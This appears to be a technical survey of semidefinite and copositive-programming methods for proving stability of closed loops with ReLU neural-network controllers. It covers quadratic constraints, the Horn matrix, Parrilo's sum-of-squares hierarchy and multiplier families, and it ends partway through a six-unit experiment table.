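# Copositive programming and semidefinite relaxations for certifying ReLU neural-network controllers: conservatism and computational cost

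## How a controller with ReLU units is proved stable

A feedback controller reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, at regular intervals and computes the input that steers it. The plant and controller together form a closed loop. In much recent research, the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller. Many of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

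Certifying such a controller means proving, by a computation on the network's weights, that the closed loop has a desired property. This property is usually stability, meaning that the state returns to its equilibrium from every starting state. Simulation is easier, but it covers only the starting states that are tried. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) cite this lack of a formal guarantee as the reason to seek proofs in safety-critical uses.

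The stability proofs covered here use semidefinite programming, which minimises a linear function while requiring certain matrices that depend affinely on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite. Solvers handle such problems reliably at moderate size. The ReLU network must be represented by a set of quadratic inequalities, and the choice of inequalities affects which loops can be proved stable. The tightest sets involve copositive matrices, but copositivity is hard to check, so practical tests use simpler substitutes. A test is conservative if it misses some stable loops, and the discussion below examines the trade-off between conservatism and computing time.

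### The loop as a linear system with ReLU feedback

The first step separates the linear operations from the ReLU units. In a simple example, the plant is x(k+1) = Fx(k) + Gu(k), where x is the state, u the control input and k the time step, and the network has two hidden layers and no bias terms. The first layer receives W₁x, the second receives W₂ times the outputs of the first, and u is W₃ times the outputs of the second. Yin and colleagues collect the inputs of all units in both layers in one vector v, and their outputs in another vector w. The weights then form a single linear map from (x, w) to (u, v), and the only nonlinear step is w = ReLU(v), applied to each entry.

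Substituting u into the plant gives a loop of the following general form, with a disturbance d and an output e added so that performance can be measured as well:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁ w(k) + B₂ d(k)

v(k) = C₁ x(k) + D₁₁ w(k) + D₁₂ d(k)

e(k) = C₂ x(k) + D₂₁ w(k) + D₂₂ d(k)

w(k) = ReLU(v(k))

For the two-layer network, with semicolons separating matrix rows, A = F, B₁ = G[0 W₃], C₁ = [W₁; 0] and D₁₁ = [0 0; W₂ 0]. The length n of v and w is the total number of ReLU units across all layers. This arrangement is a Lurye system (also spelled Lur'e or Lurie), which is a linear system in feedback with a memoryless nonlinearity. Control theorists have studied such systems since the first half of the 1940s. Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, have the same form, as Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated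 ReLU*. Much of the evidence on these tests therefore comes from recurrent networks with no separate plant.

When D₁₁ is not zero, v appears on both sides of its equation, and the loop is well defined only if that equation has exactly one solution. A layered network always has exactly one solution, because the layers can be solved in order. For general D₁₁, it is sufficient that the largest singular value of D₁₁ is below one, as Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024) assume in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*.

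If the network has no biases, multiplying the starting state by a positive number multiplies the whole trajectory by that number, so a loop that is stable near the origin is stable everywhere. Nishinaka and colleagues prove this for continuous time, and the same scaling argument works step by step in discrete time. The argument fails when there are biases. If a unit's input is 1 at equilibrium, changing that input by v changes the output by max(v, −1), which can be negative. Yin and colleagues therefore use bounds that hold only near the equilibrium, and certify an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop returns to it. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that global stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU networks that have biases, so no method can settle every case.

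### Quadratic constraints and the decrease of V

A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if its quadratic form is nonnegative for every vector, and negative definite if its quadratic form is negative for every nonzero vector.

The network enters the proof through a quadratic constraint. This is an inequality

[v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] ≥ 0 for every v, with w = ReLU(v),

where M is a symmetric matrix of size 2n and ᵀ denotes the transpose. M is the multiplier. The solver may choose it freely within some family of matrices for which the inequality is known to hold.

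Stability comes from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory much as energy falls in a system with friction. The standard choice is V(x) = xᵀPx with P positive semidefinite. Let R = [C₁ D₁₁ D₁₂; 0 I 0], the matrix that turns (x, w, d) into (v, w), and define

L = [A B₁ B₂]ᵀ P [A B₁ B₂] − [I 0 0]ᵀ P [I 0 0] + [C₂ D₂₁ D₂₂]ᵀ [C₂ D₂₁ D₂₂] − γ² [0 0 I]ᵀ [0 0 I] + Rᵀ M R.

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) state in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* that if some P, M and γ make L negative definite, then the system's state converges to zero from every start when d = 0, and the ℓ2 gain from d to e is below γ. The ℓ2 gain is the largest ratio of the output's size to the disturbance's size, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. L depends linearly on P, M and γ², so finding the smallest γ² is a semidefinite program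 whenever the family of multipliers permits it.

The proof is short. Evaluate the quadratic form of L at (x(k), w(k), d(k)) on any trajectory. Because L is negative definite, there is a small ε > 0 with

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + |e(k)|² − γ²|d(k)|² + [v(k); w(k)]ᵀ M [v(k); w(k)] ≤ −ε(|x(k)|² + |w(k)|² + |d(k)|²).

The term with M is nonnegative because w(k) = ReLU(v(k)), so removing it from the left side keeps the inequality true. With d = 0, the inequality gives V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −ε|x(k)|². Since V is never negative, summing over all steps bounds the total of |x(k)|² by V(x(0))/ε. This total is finite, so x(k) must go to zero. For the gain, summing the inequality with d restored and x(0) = 0 shows that the total of |e(k)|² is at most (γ² − ε) times the total of |d(k)|².

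Anyone who wants stability alone can delete d and e and the blocks that belong to them.

L must be negative definite for all vectors (x, w, d), including those in which w is not the output of the ReLU units, which no trajectory reaches. V may well grow at these points, so the term with M must be negative enough to offset the growth. A good multiplier is therefore nonnegative on the graph of the ReLU and strongly negative off it.

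### Three relations, and a loop with one unit

For a single unit, w = ReLU(v) holds exactly when

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, and w(w − v) = 0.

The equation requires w = 0 or w = v. If w = 0, the second relation gives v ≤ 0; if w = v, the first gives v ≥ 0. Either way, w is the larger of v and zero. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (Ebihara, Waki and colleagues, 2022) credits this description to earlier work on the robustness of image classifiers and on piecewise affine systems.

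The equation is already quadratic, so it can be used directly in the test. For any number q, positive or negative, it gives 2qw(v − w) = 0, which corresponds to the multiplier M = [0, q; q, −2q].

Consider the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.2 ReLU(x(k)), a plant with coefficient 0.5 and a controller with one unit. With V = x², the matrix that has to be negative definite is

[−0.75, −0.6+q; −0.6+q, 1.44−2q].

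The test fails at q = 0 because the lower right entry is 1.44. That entry is the growth of V at x = 0, w = 1, a point that never occurs in the loop. The matrix at q = 1 is [−0.75, 0.4; 0.4, −0.56]. Its diagonal is negative and its determinant is 0.42 − 0.16 = 0.26, so it is negative definite and the loop is stable. Any q between about 0.73 and 1.97 also works.

For the general loop x(k+1) = ax(k) + b ReLU(x(k)), write c = a + b. The state gets multiplied by a when it is negative and by c when it is positive. The test matrix is [a²−1, ab+q; ab+q, b²−2q], with determinant −q² + 2q(1 − ac) − b². This is largest at q = 1 − ac, where it equals

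(1 − ac)² − (c − a)² = (1 − a²)(1 − c²).

The upper left entry requires |a| < 1, and the determinant can then be positive only if |c| < 1. So a suitable q exists exactly when |a| < 1 and |a+b| < 1. These are also the exact conditions for x² to shrink at every step from every nonzero state, so the quadratic constraint adds no conservatism. Finsler's lemma extends this result to one unit with any number of states. Once V is fixed, the test with the single number q is still exact.

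The best q in this example, 1 − ac, is positive when |a| and |c| are below one. The proof therefore needs only w(v − w) ≥ 0, which also holds for tanh and every other function whose graph lies between the lines w = 0 and w = v. The certificate is valid for all of these functions, so the proof has not yet used any property specific to the ReLU.

### Two units, and why copositive matrices are needed

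With two units, the equations alone are no longer enough to prove stability. An example is the unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with the network u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the network computes u = −x, and the closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.2x(k), which is stable.

The test with one number per unit cannot prove stability here. With v₁ = x and v₂ = −x, its constraints are w₁(w₁ − x) = 0 and w₂(w₂ + x) = 0. Both hold at x = 1 with both units off (w₁ = w₂ = 0). The next state would then be 1.2, and V = x² would rise by 0.44 whatever weights the solver gives to the two equations. Real ReLU units cannot both be off when x = 1, because the linear relation w₁ ≥ v₁ requires w₁ to be at least 1. The test uses neither this relation nor the other linear one, so it does not exclude the point.

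A linear relation does not fit into a quadratic test directly. A quadratic form takes the same value at (v, w) and at (−v, −w), so it cannot distinguish an output from its negative. Squaring does not help either: w² ≥ 0 is true of every number. Information survives if one multiplies two different nonnegative quantities. In the example, w₁ − v₁ and w₂ − v₂ are both nonnegative, hence

(w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) ≥ 0.

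At the troublesome point the left side is (−1)(1) = −1, which is what the test lacked. Add this product with weight 2, and the two equations with q = 1 each. The whole quadratic form then becomes

−(w₁ − 0.8x)² − (w₂ + 0.8x)² − 0.28x²,

which is negative except at zero. The loop now has its certificate.

Copositive matrices generalise this step. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if rᵀQr ≥ 0 for every vector r with nonnegative entries. For example, [0, 1; 1, 0] is copositive because its quadratic form, 2r₁r₂, is nonnegative when r₁ and r₂ are. It is not positive semidefinite, because the form equals −2 at (1, −1). For n ReLU units, the vector r = [w − v; w] has 2n entries, all nonnegative by the two linear relations. Every 2n × 2n copositive matrix Q therefore gives a valid quadratic constraint rᵀQr ≥ 0. Ebihara and colleagues introduced these constraints into the stability analysis of recurrent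 networks as copositive multipliers.

A positive semidefinite Q would not help here. Its quadratic form is nonnegative for every vector, whether or not a ReLU produced that vector, so adding such a term to a matrix that must be negative definite only makes that condition harder to satisfy. Only matrices that are copositive but not positive semidefinite help. This also explains why the case of one unit needed no such matrix. With r = (w − v, w), the only product of two different entries is w(w − v), which the equation already sets to zero.

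### Where a true property can escape the test

The loop is proved stable if the solver finds P and M. Failure to find them is inconclusive, as Nishinaka and colleagues emphasize, because the loop may be unstable or the test may be too weak. The form of V, the family of multipliers, and the condition that replaces copositivity in the computation can each weaken the test.

A quadratic V can fail to prove stability even with one unit. Let a = −2 and a + b = 0.1, so that x(k+1) = −2x(k) + 2.1 ReLU(x(k)). From −1 the state goes to 2, then to 0.2, then to 0.02, and every other trajectory also converges to zero. But in one dimension every quadratic V is a multiple of x², which rises from 1 to 4 on the first step, so no multiplier can make the test succeed. The one-unit loop is stable whenever a, a + b and a(a + b) are all below one. This region is unbounded, but the quadratic test certifies only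 the square |a| < 1, |a + b| < 1.

A richer V closes the gap. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) proposes a function that is quadratic in the current and next states together. For the loop above, x(k)² + x(k+1)² is enough, since it falls from 5 to 4.04 to 0.0404 when the state starts at −1. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets V fall over a block of several steps instead of at each one. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) replaces the quadratic function with a ReLU function on a bounded region. All three methods can prove more loops stable, but they make V more complicated to find or check.

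In the two-unit example, V = x² was adequate but the diagonal constraints on the multipliers were not. The size of such a loss is clearest in a related problem, where the nonlinearity is any nondecreasing function with slope at most κ. The standard tool there has for decades been the O'Shea–Zames–Falb family of multipliers, and one conjecture held that this family can certify every stable system. *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (Kharitenko, 2026) refutes the conjecture with a second-order plant. The standard family certifies that plant only up to κ ≈ 1.84, while a family defined by copositivity conditions certifies it up to 2.1466. Instability is provable from 2.1471 on, so almost the entire gap was due to the multipliers. The new test needs many more conditions, because it links N time steps through (N+1)! matrix conditions. The value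 2.1466 first appears at N = 5, which requires 720 of them. These nonlinearities are more general than the ReLU, and the figures do not carry over to networks, but reducing conservatism also requires more conditions there. The family of all valid multipliers for n ReLU units requires 2ⁿ copositivity conditions.

The remaining difficulty is that deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. Practical programs therefore require Q to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. Every such sum is copositive, so every certificate found this way is valid. Q had only nonnegative entries in the two-unit example, and Kharitenko's 2.1466 also came from this substitute, so it added little conservatism in either case. But from size five on, some copositive matrices are not such sums, and a loop whose proof depends on one of them will fail the test.

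## The five-by-five matrix at which the semidefinite replacement first fails

### Why copositivity is hard to check

If a matrix Q is not copositive, some vector r with nonnegative entries gives rᵀQr < 0. Any such r is a proof, and checking it only requires computing rᵀQr. For integer matrices, *Integer matrices that are not copositive have certificates* (2013) shows that some such r can be written in at most a constant times b^(3/2) bits, where b is the number of bits in Q.

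Nobody has found comparably short evidence that works for every copositive matrix. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that recognising matrices that are not copositive is NP-complete, so every problem whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs can be translated into it. Recognising copositive matrices is the complementary problem and is therefore co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove P = NP, and short, checkable proofs for all copositive matrices would prove NP = co-NP, but most complexity theorists expect neither equality to hold.

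These statements describe the worst case as matrices grow. Many individual matrices are easy to check, and tridiagonal ones take only linear time. *A Complete Semidefinite Algorithm for Detecting Copositive Matrices and Tensors* (2017) gives a semidefinite procedure that can certify any single copositive matrix, including those on the boundary, where the form is zero at some nonzero nonnegative vector and most earlier methods struggle. In a stability test, however, Q is unknown and the solver has to find it together with P, so checking one matrix is not enough and copositivity must enter as a constraint that covers all candidate matrices at once.

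### A semidefinite matrix plus a nonnegative one

Write the usual substitute for copositivity as Q = S + N, where S is the positive semidefinite part and N the nonnegative one. Every r with nonnegative entries then gives

rᵀQr = rᵀSr + rᵀNr ≥ 0,

because the first term is nonnegative for every vector and the second is a sum of products of nonnegative numbers. A solver can handle this directly: S is one more unknown matrix, and each entry of Q − S must be at least zero. Ebihara and colleagues and Vahedi Noori and colleagues both use this replacement for their ReLU multipliers.

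For small matrices it loses nothing. Take Q = [a, c; c, b]. Copositivity requires a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and c ≥ −√(ab), and then

rᵀQr = (√a r₁ − √b r₂)² + 2(c + √(ab)) r₁r₂,

which is a square plus a product with a nonnegative coefficient. Diananda proved in 1962 that a decomposition of this kind exists for every copositive matrix up to size four, as Vargas and Laurent (2023), in *Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph*, recount. Since Q has two rows for each ReLU unit, the replacement is exact for one or two units. From three units on, Diananda's theorem no longer applies.

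### The Horn matrix

The theorem stops at four because of a particular matrix of size five. Place the numbers 1 to 5 on a circle, and put 1 on the diagonal, −1 between neighbours and +1 everywhere else:

H = [1, −1, 1, 1, −1; −1, 1, −1, 1, 1; 1, −1, 1, −1, 1; 1, 1, −1, 1, −1; −1, 1, 1, −1, 1].

This is the Horn matrix. To see that it is copositive, take any x with nonnegative entries. If x₅ ≥ x₄, write

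xᵀHx = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅)² + 4x₂x₄ + 4x₃(x₅ − x₄),

and if x₄ ≥ x₅, write

xᵀHx = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅)² + 4x₂x₅ + 4x₁(x₄ − x₅).

Expanding both identities confirms that they hold for all x, and in each case every term on the right is nonnegative. The proof needs a different formula for each case, whereas a sum S + N would have to provide one formula that works for both.

H cannot be written as S + N with S positive semidefinite and N entrywise nonnegative. Hall and Newman proved this in 1963, and Vargas and Laurent give a short argument using points where xᵀHx = 0. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let u = eᵢ + eᵢ₊₁, with e₆ = e₁. Then uᵀHu = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If H were S + N, then uᵀSu and uᵀNu would be nonnegative and sum to zero, so both would be zero. Since S is positive semidefinite, uᵀSu = 0 implies Su = 0. This holds for every i, so adjacent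 entries in each row of S are negatives of each other, as are the last and first. Going from the first entry through the row and back to the first changes the sign five times, so that entry equals its own negative and must be zero. The rest of the row is then zero too, so S = 0 and H = N, which is impossible because H has negative entries.

The construction needs an odd number of steps around the circle. With four steps, it gives the matrix with −1 between neighbours and +1 between opposites. This matrix equals vvᵀ for v = (1, −1, 1, −1), so it is positive semidefinite.

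### How much the relaxation misses

One might hope that H is a borderline case that a little slack would repair, since its form touches zero. The slack it needs is considerable. Raise the diagonal of H from 1 to t and look for a suitable S. Averaging S over the five rotations of the circle does no harm, so S can have t on the diagonal, −1 between neighbours and one common value c elsewhere. (Entries below −1 between neighbours only make things worse.) The eigenvalues that matter are

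t − 2 + 2c and t − 0.618 − 1.618c.

The first is nonnegative only if c ≥ 1 − t/2, and the second only if c ≤ (t − 0.618)/1.618. Some c satisfies both conditions exactly when t ≥ √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. Vargas and Laurent give the same threshold for raising all the +1 entries together.

At t = 1.2, the form is therefore at least 0.2|x|² for every nonnegative x, so the matrix lies well inside the set of copositive matrices, but it is still not a sum S + N. If the only multipliers that prove a given loop stable lie in this region, a small perturbation will not make the relaxed test succeed.

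### Multiplying the form before testing it

Tighter replacements start from a substitution. Every nonnegative number is a square, so a matrix Q of size m is copositive exactly when

p(y) = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ yᵢ² yⱼ²

is nonnegative for all real y. A sufficient condition is that p is a sum of squares of polynomials, and semidefinite programming can test that: p is a sum of squares if and only if p = zᵀGz for some positive semidefinite matrix G, where z lists the monomials that may occur in the squares. Here this turns out to be the relaxation already described, since p is a sum of squares exactly when Q = S + N.

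In his thesis of 2000, Parrilo proposed multiplying first. De Klerk and Pasechnik turned the idea into a sequence of conditions in 2002. Level r requires

(y₁² + … + yₘ²)ʳ p(y)

to be a sum of squares. The factor is positive away from the origin, so success at any level proves Q copositive. Each level also contains the one before, because multiplying a sum of squares by another gives a third.

For the Horn matrix, level 1 is enough. In terms of x rather than y, Parrilo's identity is

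(x₁ + … + x₅) xᵀHx = Σᵢ xᵢ (Hx)ᵢ² + 4(x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₄x₅ + x₃x₅x₁ + x₄x₁x₂ + x₅x₂x₃).

Here (Hx)ᵢ is the i-th entry of Hx. Each term on the right is a product of nonnegative factors, so the proof no longer needs a case distinction. Replacing xᵢ by yᵢ² makes each term a sum of squares. For a general Q, level 1 requires m positive semidefinite matrices S₁, …, Sₘ instead of one, such that (Σxᵢ) xᵀQx − Σxᵢ xᵀSᵢx has no negative coefficients.

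De Klerk and Pasechnik also proposed a test that takes less computation and needs only linear programming. A matrix Q passes if all coefficients of (Σxᵢ)ʳ xᵀQx are nonnegative. The Horn matrix is copositive but fails this test for every r.

Another route goes back to Lasserre's work on polynomial optimisation. It uses no multiplier, but restricts x to the simplex, where the entries are nonnegative and sum to one, and writes xᵀQx there as

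σ₀ + x₁σ₁ + … + xₘσₘ,

where each σ is a sum of squares of bounded degree. Laurent and Vargas (2022), in *On the Exactness of Sum-of-Squares Approximations*, introduced such conditions for copositive matrices. With single variables as weights they are surprisingly weak. At size three they fail, at every degree, for the matrix whose form is 2x₁x₂, although that matrix has no negative entry at all. They also fail for the Horn matrix. Once products of variables may serve as weights too, degree r gives exactly Parrilo's level r − 2, so the two constructions coincide.

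### What a level costs

The vector z at level r holds all monomials of degree r + 2 in m variables. Six ReLU units require m = 12, which gives 364 monomials at level 1 and 1,365 at level 2. A full matrix G then has 66,430 free entries at level 1 and 932,295 at level 2, whereas the basic relaxation has only those of a 12 × 12 matrix S and of N.

A symmetry makes the problem much smaller than that. The polynomial does not change when any yᵢ changes sign. Shen and Zhong (2026), in *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy*, use this to average G over all sign changes, which removes every entry that links two monomials of different parity in some variable. G then splits into separate blocks. Counting them for m = 12 gives:

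| Level | Monomials | Blocks of G | Free entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | one of size 12, 66 of size 1 | 144 |
| 1 | 364 | 12 of size 12, 220 of size 1 | 1,156 |
| 2 | 1,365 | one of size 78, 66 of size 12, 495 of size 1 | 8,724 |
| 3 | 4,368 | 12 of size 78, 220 of size 12, 792 of size 1 | 54,924 |

At level 0, the block of size 12 is S, and the 66 single entries are the off-diagonal entries of N. Level 1 is computationally practical for six units, and even level 2 has no block larger than 78. Larger networks are harder because the number of equations between coefficients equals the number of monomials, which grows like mʳ⁺² for fixed r. With 100 ReLU units, m is 200, and level 1 needs 200 blocks of size 200 linked by about 1.35 million equations.

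### Which matrices the levels reach

No single level contains all copositive matrices of size five or more. Dickinson, Dür, Gijben and Hildebrand proved this in 2013 by rescaling. If D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries dᵢ, then DQD is copositive whenever Q is. Suppose that level r contained every such rescaling of some copositive Q that is not a sum S + N. In the variables zᵢ = √dᵢ yᵢ, the multiplier becomes (Σzᵢ²/dᵢ)ʳ. Fix d₁ = 1 and let the other dᵢ grow without bound. In the limit, z₁²ʳ p(z) is a sum of squares. Each square vanishes where z₁ = 0, so it is divisible by z₁². Cancelling z₁² r times shows that p is a sum of squares. Q is then a sum S + N, which contradicts the assumption.

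This dependence on scale matters for networks because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by d > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by d rescales the entries of v and w, and therefore the matrix Q, without changing the controller. The basic relaxation gives the same result either way, since D(S + N)D is again a sum of the same type. From level 1 on, the result may depend on how the weights are scaled.

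Scaling helps when the 5 × 5 matrix is known. The same four authors proved that every copositive 5 × 5 matrix with ones on the diagonal satisfies level 1. Any copositive matrix with a positive diagonal can be scaled to that form, and one with a zero on the diagonal reduces to size four, so a small semidefinite program decides every case. When Q is unknown, the right scaling is unknown too, and the constraint is no longer linear because it contains products of the two. Bodirsky, Kummer and Thom showed that the set of 5 × 5 copositive matrices is not the projection of any set defined by a linear matrix inequality, as Schweighofer and Vargas (2023) point out in *Sum-of-squares certificates for copositivity via test states*. An exact semidefinite description therefore does not exist, even with auxiliary variables.

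Every five-by-five copositive matrix belongs to some finite level of the hierarchy. Laurent and Vargas had reduced the question to the rescalings DHD of the Horn matrix H, which their method could not handle because the Horn form vanishes along infinitely many directions. Schweighofer and Vargas then proved that each rescaling belongs to some finite level.

That level depends on D. Shen and Zhong quote an exact criterion for level 1. In the numbering used here, it is 1/dᵢ ≤ 1/dⱼ + 1/dₖ for every i, where j and k are the two positions not next to i on the circle. Scaling one row and column by 1/4 and a non-neighbouring one by 4 violates it, since 4 exceeds 1 + 1/4. Adding 1/300 to every entry of the resulting matrix gives the first explicit example of a matrix that satisfies level 2 but not level 1. More extreme scalings separate levels 2 and 3, and levels 3 and 4. Shen and Zhong checked all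 three cases in exact rational arithmetic. They also proved that there are arbitrarily high levels that admit matrices the previous level does not.

These later gaps can be narrow. In the first example, adding about 0.0043 to every entry is enough to restore level 1, whereas the Horn matrix becomes a sum S + N only after about 0.106 is added to every entry.

At size six, even the union of all levels misses some copositive matrices. One example, which follows from a construction in *Exactness of Parrilo's conic approximations for copositive matrices* (2021), is the Horn matrix H with an extra row and column of zeros. If this matrix satisfied level r, then (y₁² + … + y₅² + y₆²)ʳ p(y) would be a sum of squares, where p is the Horn polynomial in the first five variables. Setting y₆ = 1 would then give a sum of squares whose lowest-degree part is p. The lowest-degree part of a sum of squares is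 also a sum of squares, but p is not one. The enlarged matrix therefore satisfies no level, although H itself satisfies level 1.

From size seven on, a copositive matrix with ones on the diagonal can still lie outside every level. One example is the block-diagonal matrix with blocks H and [1, −1; −1, 1]. Vargas and Laurent left open whether this can happen at size six, and the newest work, *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Copositive Matrices via Recursive Identities* (Baek and Vargas, 2026), does not resolve the question. It does show that the fixed multiplier causes the failure in the size-seven example. With x₁ + … + x₅ in place of the sum of all seven variables, the matrix has a certificate of the level-1 type. A stability test would have to fix such a multiplier in advance, because leaving it free would again create products of unknowns.

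Baek and Vargas also used identities that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced to settle a 2002 conjecture by de Klerk and Pasechnik about the stability number α of a graph, the largest number of vertices with no edge between any two. α is the smallest t for which t(I + A) − J is copositive, where A is the adjacency matrix and J the all-ones matrix. Replacing copositivity with the level α − 1 condition still gives the exact α for every graph. For the cycle with five vertices, α is 2 and the matrix at t = 2 is the Horn matrix with its rows and columns renumbered. Level 0 gives √5 ≈ 2.236, and level 1 gives 2. The result gives a sufficient level in advance for a large family of boundary matrices, though that level rises with α.

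Despite the failures at size six and above, the hierarchy can prove stability for any loop that copositive multipliers can certify, but the level required may be far too high to compute. The proof requires the matrix L to be negative definite, and L stays negative definite under any small enough change in Q. So if a copositive Q proves a loop stable, Q + εJ does too for small ε > 0, and its quadratic form is strictly positive at every nonzero nonnegative vector. By theorems of Pólya and Reznick, every matrix with that property satisfies some finite level of the hierarchy, whatever its size.

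Work on ReLU networks tends to stay at level 0. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) verify networks through the dual notion of completely positive matrices. They choose level 0 because higher levels add variables and constraints, and even there they find standard interior-point solvers too slow for networks of practical size.

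## A six-unit recurrent network and the first copositive multipliers

Copositive multipliers entered the stability analysis of ReLU networks through the study of ℓ2 gains. A ReLU unit never enlarges a signal, since its output is either its input or zero. The loop is therefore stable if its linear part, from w to v, has an ℓ2 gain below one. This small-gain condition does not account for w being nonnegative, so Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2020), in *l₂ Induced Norm Analysis of Discrete-Time LTI Systems for Nonnegative Input Signals*, measured the gain over nonnegative inputs only.

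The two gains can differ a lot. For example, the map from w to w₁ − w₂ has gain √2 over all inputs, reached at (1, −1), but only 1 over nonnegative inputs. A continuous-time sequel, *Induced Norm Analysis of Linear Systems for Nonnegative Input Signals* (2024), traces the idea to work on positive systems, whose signals stay nonnegative by construction.

### From gains to a multiplier

To bound the gain over nonnegative inputs by γ, one looks for a positive semidefinite P and a copositive n × n matrix Q̂ such that

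V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + |v(k)|² − γ²|w(k)|² + w(k)ᵀQ̂w(k) < 0

for every nonzero pair (x(k), w(k)). The last term is nonnegative for every input that matters, so summing over time gives the bound, much as in the stability proof. Setting Q̂ = 0 gives the ordinary gain.

With a single input, Q̂ is one nonnegative number that only makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so its best value is zero and the bound does not improve. Ebihara and colleagues avoided this by treating N successive steps as one step with N inputs, which makes products such as w(k)w(k+1) available. Their example has four states and one input, and its ordinary gain is 9.08. With N = 19, the bound for nonnegative inputs fell to 6.90, and a separate calculation showed that the true value is at least 5.95. The ordinary gain therefore overstates the gain for nonnegative inputs by more than 30 per cent.

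For ReLU networks they also gave each unit its own positive weight, replacing |v|² − γ²|w|² with vᵀΘv − wᵀΘw, where Θ is diagonal. At the end of the paper, they still worry that a small-gain argument may be too shallow compared with the theory of integral quadratic constraints, the general framework for multipliers. They propose building copositive matrices into that framework instead.

Ebihara and colleagues carried this out with the multiplier

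M = EᵀQE, with E = [−I, I; 0, I],

where Q is copositive of size 2n. E turns [v; w] into the nonnegative vector r = [w − v; w] of the first section, so M is valid because [v; w]ᵀM[v; w] = rᵀQr ≥ 0.

The upper left n × n block of Q weights the products (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ), the off-diagonal block weights (wᵢ − vᵢ)wⱼ, and the lower right block weights wᵢwⱼ. The gain condition of 2020 had only the products wᵢwⱼ, so the new family contains it. The other products matter for the unstable plant with two units in the first section, whose certificate depends on (w₁ − v₁)(w₂ − v₂).

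### Zames–Falb and polytopic multipliers

Two families of multipliers were already in use for ReLU networks. Both apply to wider classes of functions.

The Zames–Falb family (O'Shea–Zames–Falb in full) is for functions whose slope lies between 0 and 1 everywhere, with the same function acting in every unit. Such a function satisfies wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0, and for any two units it also satisfies

(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − wᵢ) − (vⱼ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0.

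Adding these inequalities with nonnegative weights gives wᵀK(v − w) ≥ 0 for a symmetric matrix K whose off-diagonal entries are at most zero and whose row and column sums are at least zero. A matrix with these two properties is doubly hyperdominant. The inequality also holds for nonsymmetric doubly hyperdominant matrices, but the proof then needs a rearrangement inequality.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe this as the largest class of constraints for slope-restricted functions. That is true of constraints of the form wᵀK(v − w) ≥ 0, but a general multiplier can do more. Kharitenko gives an example with two units, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found. With B = [0.75, 1; −2, 0.75], the inequality

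|v − w|² + |w|² + 2wᵀB(v − w) ≥ 0

holds for every such function, yet it is not the sum of a Zames–Falb constraint and a positive semidefinite form.

Polytopic multipliers require less of the function, only that its graph lies between the lines w = 0 and w = v. Then w = Δv for some diagonal matrix Δ with entries δᵢ between 0 and 1, and M is valid if

[I; Δ]ᵀ M [I; Δ]

is positive definite for every such Δ. This is an infinite number of conditions. To make it finite, one requires the diagonal entries of the lower right block of M to be at most zero. For fixed v, the quadratic form is then concave in each δᵢ separately, so its minimum occurs where every δᵢ is 0 or 1. That leaves 2ⁿ matrices to check, or 64 for six units. The extra requirement excludes some valid multipliers. Biertümpfel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Exact, Finite Dimensional Representation for Full-Block, Circle Criterion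 Multipliers*, later gave the first exact finite description of the whole set.

When every δᵢ is 0 or 1, Δ is an activation pattern, a record of which units are on. A ReLU network produces a given pattern only for inputs v with matching signs, but the polytopic condition requires positivity for all v, so it uses no information about signs despite requiring exponential computation.

### The experiment

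Ebihara and colleagues compared the families on the recurrent network x(k+1) = W ReLU(x(k)), which has six states and six units. Each row of this table lists the weights that leave one unit, which form a column of W:

| From unit | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | To 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.50 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.24 | b | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
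| 3 | 0.02 + a | −0.01 | 0.23 | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| 4 | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.47 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| 6 | −0.12 | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.28 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

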